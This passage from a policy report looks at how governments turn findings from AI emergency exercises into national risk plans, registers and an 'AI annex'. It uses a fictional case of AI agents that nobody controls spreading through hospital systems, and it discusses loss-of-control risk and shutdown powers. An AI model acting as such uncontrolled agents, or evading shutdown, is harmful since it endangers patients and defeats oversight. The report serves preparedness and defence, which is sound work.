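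Recording predictions before an exercise takes very little effort. In the hospital case, the planners and a few outside experts could each write down which step will fail and how long it will take. If most of them expect the lawyers to need 40 minutes, the government could have found the problem by asking them. If none of them expect it, they have learned something from the exercise and can't later claim to have known it all along. Evaluators should also decide beforehand which problems they will count. They can record any others as questions for the next run.

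The evaluators should not work for the organisation that wrote the scenario. RAND's own analysts designed Robot Insurgency, filled many of the seats, took the notes and decided what the main issues were. This is normal in wargaming, whose "guild-like communities" (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021, *Wargaming as a Methodology*) have often resisted the methods of social science. An inexpensive first step is to have an outsider score some of the transcripts independently and check how often the two sets of scores agree. Skryabina and colleagues had a second researcher do this for two of their interviews, and the two researchers agreed at least 88 per cent of the time.

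Comparison groups take the most work, but they would best answer the sceptic's question about the new law. The minister assumes that the government was slow because it lacked a power, but the lawyers had three laws that might have applied, so a draft order under one of them might be enough. Organisers could give 20 teams the existing law, another 20 the existing law and a draft order, and the last 20 the new power. The evaluators would not know which teams had which. If the teams with the draft order are as fast as those with the new power, parliament need not pass a new law.

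## How findings enter a national risk plan

The after-action report on the hospital exercise gave one official the task of agreeing a legal basis for cutting off a cloud customer. The lack of a legal basis could also matter if AI agents attacked banks or water companies, but the officials who plan for those emergencies may never read a report about hospitals. They will learn of the finding only if it changes the documents used to decide what the whole government prepares for.

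### How the British system is meant to work

In the UK, the main document of this kind is the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. Each risk has a lead department, which handles the subject day to day. That department estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do, and describes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that departments look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious threats such as cyberattacks, because these change faster. Panels of experts then challenge the results.

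The public version is the national risk register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

The government also collects the worst-case scenarios in a set of planning assumptions, which the National Capabilities Assessment uses as its standard. The new central red team examined the assessment's 23 response capabilities in 2026.

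The UK government uses the capabilities assessment to help decide what to rehearse. In its July 2025 update, the government described a programme of one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030, based partly on the previous assessment. Officials also prioritise a risk for exercises if its assessment changes a lot, for example because they now expect it to do much more harm. After an exercise, the lead department should correct the faults found and update its assessment of the risk.

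Some people doubt that lead departments are the right owners. The fire chiefs' national lead for resilience proposed a single lead agency, and other witnesses told a House of Lords committee that the system was better at responding to emergencies than preparing for them. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the security minister, Dame Angela Eagle, replied that a separate organisation would have to prepare for everything without any of the specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, added that departments would come to see resilience as a separate task instead of part of all their work.

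These are good arguments for emergencies that clearly fall to one department. If the power fails, the energy department already knows the people who can restore it. Responsibility for dealing with AI agents in hospital computers could plausibly fall to the health department, the police or whoever oversees technology.

The government has partly dealt with this problem for "whole-system" emergencies, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. Since Covid-19, the Cabinet Office has shared the lead on these with the relevant department. It has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for taking charge of the response. An AI emergency would get the same treatment only if the government first recognised it as a risk of that kind.

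### Where a finding can get lost

Suppose the hospital exercise had taken place in the UK. The finding that nobody had compared the three laws would have to survive six steps:

| Step | What should happen | How officials could lose the finding |
|---|---|---|
| After-action report | Evaluators write that nobody had compared the three laws. | They write that "legal issues need clarifying". |
| Ownership | One department agrees to fix it. | Each department thinks the job belongs to another. |
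| Risk assessment | The owner adds the legal delay to the worst-case scenario. | The scenario still assumes that the provider acts on request. |
| Capabilities assessment | Assessors ask whether the government can cut off a cloud customer. | None of the capabilities they assess covers it. |
| Law and money | Ministers approve the order or change the law. | They put it off because another crisis seems more urgent. |
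| Next exercise | Officials issue the order again while an evaluator times them. | The next exercise is about something else. |

Ownership is probably the weakest step, because the later steps depend on it. The government promised to publish its detailed expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025, but the Cabinet Office moved the date to autumn 2026 in its 2026 progress report. The delay left departments without written minimum standards for the lead role, although delays like this are common and often harmless.

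The capabilities assessment could leave out an AI finding in a way that is harder to notice. The Cabinet Office's progress report gives only the number of national capabilities, but it names those that officials have assessed locally. These include evacuation, floods, telecommunications and cyber, and none is specific to AI. Assessors could put the power to cut off a cloud customer under "cyber", but they might then check only whether hospitals can restore their systems.

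The government is also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that might help with this. It starts from the country's capabilities and assesses how well they would work across a broader range of scenarios. The pilot resembles the capability rating described earlier, and it would suit a finding that applies to hospitals, banks and water companies alike.

The last step is difficult because there are so few national exercises. Many risks call for the same capabilities, so the government does not need to rehearse each one separately, which would take 87 years at one exercise a year. But a corrective action may still wait a long time for an exercise on the same subject. Planners can shorten the wait by including the task in an exercise on a different subject. For example, the large exercise planned for 2027 is about home defence and includes cyberattacks, so officials could use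 it to practise the order to the cloud provider.

Technical findings are easier to act on because the team that finds a software flaw can often fix it too. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. A dispute over legal powers is harder to resolve because the people who notice it in an exercise can seldom settle it themselves.

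The government is also testing options for a single online store of exercise material, and the emergency services have relaunched their own system for sharing lessons. These tools will help planners look up what earlier exercises found. They would not have solved the problem after Exercise Cygnus, because officials had already listed its lessons but left most of the work unfinished.

### AI's place in the register

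The British government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, is a distinct event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk, such as climate change, damages the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method and publishes the results in a separate analysis.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied on its behalf in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss of control.

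A second question was how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered by describing research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. That research may make an emergency less likely, but Narayan did not name a body that would bring departments together to prepare for one.

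The guide to the July 2026 edition still gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk. It also describes several new acute risks that AI could cause or worsen, including a widespread digital failure and cyberattacks on water companies and data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the chance of the data-centre attack at 5 to 25 per cent. The attack's impact rating is moderate, which covers up to 200 deaths.

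AI therefore enters the acute part of the register mainly as something that worsens other emergencies. Each department has to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks it owns. This works well for findings about misuse. If an exercise showed that criminals with AI agents could close twenty hospitals in a morning, the owner of the cyberattack risk could raise its impact score. But no department is the obvious owner of a finding about agents that nobody controls.

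The guide acknowledges that the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so outsiders cannot rule out an entry on loss of control in the classified assessment. But a secret entry would do little to help a hospital or local council prepare.

On 12 October, Narayan announced that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were involved. Ministers would also consider how organisations could report near misses. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out in the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers.

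On 27 November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took some online services offline as a precaution, but payments continued. Three days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that attackers had used AI tools. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

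The UK now has an AI taskforce, a cabinet committee on AI and a team writing a plan for AI incidents. This is a big change from March, when the minister could name no coordinating body. A cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, but hospitals also need someone to call at any hour during an incident, and the government has not publicly named the department that would take those calls.

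### Should an AI emergency have its own entry?

If the government added an acute AI emergency to the risk assessment, a department would have to take responsibility for it, estimate its likelihood and impact, and write a worst-case scenario for experts to challenge. Officials could then check their capabilities against that scenario and consider it for a national exercise. If they judged the risk catastrophic, the Cabinet Office would share the lead and write an operational plan.

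One argument against a separate entry is that the cause of an emergency often makes little difference to the preparations needed. According to the guide, the UK prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records and spare staff, whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent caused the failure. A separate entry would then duplicate work on cyberattacks and power cuts.

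This argument applies to coping with the damage but not to stopping it. The government can wait for the software company to fix a faulty update. To stop AI agents, it may have to suspend cloud accounts in several countries while the agents react. British pandemic planning had the same weakness before Covid-19. The Cabinet Office also concedes in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the major incidents governments are set up to handle.

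Another objection, that nobody can estimate the likelihood, matters less than it seems because the register uses only five broad bands, and the lowest covers everything below 0.2 per cent. One analyst might put the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 200,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200, but both fall in the lowest band. An estimate of 1 in 50 would fall two bands higher, and the register could show that range. The register already includes a national power cut, which the government considers unlikely but catastrophic.

 

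A single official scenario could also narrow everyone's thinking, as the influenza scenario did. The government is reviewing its method so that departments consider several scenarios for each risk, but the changes will not take effect until 2027. Until then, it could split an AI entry into several versions, much as the register has separate entries for flooding from rivers, the sea and surface water. In one version criminals could direct the agents, in another nobody could control them, and in a third a widely used model could fail.

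A new entry might also encourage departments to leave AI to the entry's owner. Hargreaves thought that organisations in local emergency planning would similarly pass their responsibilities on to any new body. The government can limit this by keeping the present rule that every department must show how AI affects its own risks.

On balance, the case for including an entry in the plan is stronger than the case against, mainly because the government would have to name who is responsible for the risk. The main drawback is the time it would take officials, which is small compared with the harm of having to work out who is in charge during an attack.

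### How the American system differs

In the United States, the National Security Council sets the topics of the national exercises and FEMA runs them, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. FEMA can record that two departments disagreed about who was in charge, but it cannot order either one to defer to the other.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons and corrective actions from its reviews of real disasters. The exercise programme did record its corrective actions, but it was slow to retest them.

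Findings about AI could enter American plans in several ways. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for changes to CISA's incident-response playbooks to cover AI systems, and for agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs. These are sensible steps for a federal agency whose own AI system fails or is attacked, but they do not establish who would lead the response if AI agents attacked hospitals across the country.

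CISA also issued new guidance to its staff in November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reports that the guidance sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. An exercise finding about a missing capability would fit under the agency's ability to respond.

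The most important route may be the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the areas it will examine, including finance, energy, transport, emergency services, biosecurity and water. The task force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

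The task force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the charter. It is therefore better suited to handling an exercise finding that officials did not know their powers than a finding that they lacked a power, which only Congress could grant. The players in Robot Insurgency raised the possibility of such a gap when they doubted whether the government could shut down dangerous machines at all.

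Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Its defenders can reply that a group that includes the vice president and defence secretary can settle disputes that FEMA can't. The task force may also continue beyond 120 days or hand its work to a government agency. A handover would be useful because somebody has to track the recommendations after the report comes out.

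### What an AI annex would contain

An annex is the part of a national plan that deals with one kind of emergency. The British government is reviving its "war books", which set out how departments would respond to a conflict. Eagle told the Lords committee that ministers need a war book so that they are not making things up as they go along. An AI annex would likewise give ministers a plan to follow in an AI emergency.

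For the fictional country in the hospital exercise, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lead agency | The cyber agency leads at first. The crisis centre takes over at the threshold below. |
| Escalation threshold | Five hospitals lose important systems within an hour, whatever the cause. |
| Legal powers | A draft order for each action, with the law it relies on and the officials who can sign it. |
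| Company contacts | Night numbers for staff who can suspend accounts or release logs. |
| Allied channels | A named duty officer in each partner country, and a line that works if ordinary networks fail. |
| Retest date | Within six months, or sooner if tests show that agents have become much faster. |

Planners can calculate the threshold by working backwards from the harm they want to avoid. In the hospital case, the deadline is 10:30, when the agents reach the twentieth hospital. With the annex removing the argument over who is in charge, the remaining work takes 47 minutes: 22 to get the developer's logs, 10 to complete the draft order and 15 for the cloud provider to carry it out.

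If the crisis centre took over when ten hospitals were down, at 09:40, the provider would suspend the accounts at 10:27, with three minutes to spare. If it took over when five were down, at 09:15, the provider would suspend them at 10:02. The lower threshold is better, even though it will produce more false alarms, because a needless meeting takes up only one morning for a few officials.

Drastic actions need stronger evidence than meetings do. The crisis centre can meet on weak evidence because it can easily stand down, but suspending an account that runs radiotherapy bookings harms patients even if the alarm is false. The annex could let a duty official call the meeting alone, but require a second official to confirm the evidence before an order is signed.

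The threshold should not depend on knowing that AI is involved. Three days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, investigations were continuing, and Burnham based his conclusion about AI on the speed and nature of the attackers' activity. A rule that began "when AI agents attack" might not have applied until the worst was over. A rule based on the number of hospitals affected would also apply to a faulty software update, which would be an emergency too.

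Legal duties to report attacks will not make reporting fast enough. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but in the hospital case the agents would reach all sixty hospitals by 13:50 on the first day. The deadline is useful for collecting lessons and warning others about slower attacks, but the annex works only if hospitals telephone within minutes.

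### Powers, companies and allies

The British argument over a "kill switch" shows why an annex should list specific powers. In September 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the bill that would let the state intervene in an emergency if a model malfunctioned. He argued that the government had no clear legal power to order a shutdown. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports that the government answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them abroad.

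The government is right about a general switch, since no British order could recall an open-weight model. But its answer doesn't cover narrower powers. An order to a data centre in Britain to cut off one customer could work even if the model came from abroad. The annex should therefore list each action separately, such as suspending an account or disconnecting a building, and record whether a law allows it. The government is reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets it make emergency regulations in the most serious cases, and expects to report in March 2027. Any gaps that an exercise finds before then could go straight into the review.

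Arranging company contacts takes more than compiling a list of telephone numbers. According to Eagle, small firms get advice, large firms get information about risks, and owners of critical infrastructure are regulated. An AI developer could be essential to the response but fall outside the regulated group. The bill would regulate data centres, which would help with cutting off customers but less with getting a developer's logs.

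A government can also lose access to AI developers. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with AI companies and the US government to retain the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to new models. For each step that needs a foreign developer's help, the annex should therefore include an alternative that does not, even if it is slower.

Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day after the November attack, which shows that a prime minister can reach AI companies' leaders quickly. But those calls were about the pace of AI research, and a chief executive would rarely be the person who can suspend an account. The annex needs the phone numbers of the engineers who can, and someone should ring them regularly at night.

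Governments also need to practise communicating with allies. The Irish Times reports that every national team at Nato's Cyber Coalition exercise in December 2026 had lawyers who worked through the legal side of international cooperation. Ireland's team in Dublin also included members of the Massachusetts National Guard, which has long-standing links with the Irish military. An AI exercise could use such a partnership to test a simple request, such as asking the other country to cut off an account there, and time the response.

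Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 to a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly. If they do, the annex could refer to the compact's reporting channel. Until then, planners have to rely on the contacts they already have.

The retest date matters more for AI than for most emergencies, because a plan can stop working without anyone changing it. The 47-minute response works only if the agents take more than about three minutes to reach each new hospital. If they were faster, they would reach the twentieth hospital before the provider could act, even if the crisis centre took over at the fifth. The annex should state this limit so that an evaluator who measures faster agents knows to call for a new plan.

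The annex should also list its assumptions about the wider world. Officials hope departments will use the UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030 as a shared baseline, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Planners could note in which of these scenarios the annex would still work, and rewrite it early if events moved towards one where it would not.

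### Publishing the results

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it. The UK government has promised only to publish the findings of its largest exercises within 12 months, and it may withhold them for "justifiable reasons", such as national security. Its update gives no deadline for an action plan.

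Early findings from Pegasus informed the new pandemic strategy within about five months of the exercise's third phase, so officials evidently had usable conclusions long before the full report. The government attributes the wait for that report to the time needed for debriefing, evaluation and review, which is a fair explanation for such a large exercise.

AI improves so quickly that a company that learned of a weakness a year after an exercise would be preparing for a much weaker attacker than the one it now faced. The government could publish a short list of corrective actions after three months and the full analysis later.

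Secrecy has benefits, though. If the government published that it needs 110 minutes to suspend an account, attackers would know how long they had. Players may also be less willing to admit mistakes if they expect to read about them in a newspaper. British financial regulators deal with both problems by publishing only anonymous summaries of their live tests.

A similar division would work for AI exercises. The government could publish the number of findings, the department responsible for each, the deadline and whether anyone has tested the fix. It could keep response times, telephone numbers and the names of vulnerable hospitals secret. Members of Parliament with security clearance could see the full version and check that officials had not hidden a finding just because it was embarrassing.

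American agencies publish less, which limits who can use the findings. FEMA keeps the results of its national exercises private, and NIST never published its report on the red-teaming event of October 2024. Developers who did not take part could have used that report to check their own systems for the same faults.

The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions gives the British government a chance to do better. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) quotes Burnham telling MPs that officials had put "a well-rehearsed plan" into action. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that there is no evidence the attackers took personal data. The rehearsal may have limited the damage, or the attack may have been weak. The department is to carry out an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government. If it publishes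 what officials had rehearsed, what they did on the day and where the two differed, other departments could judge whether their own rehearsals are likely to help.
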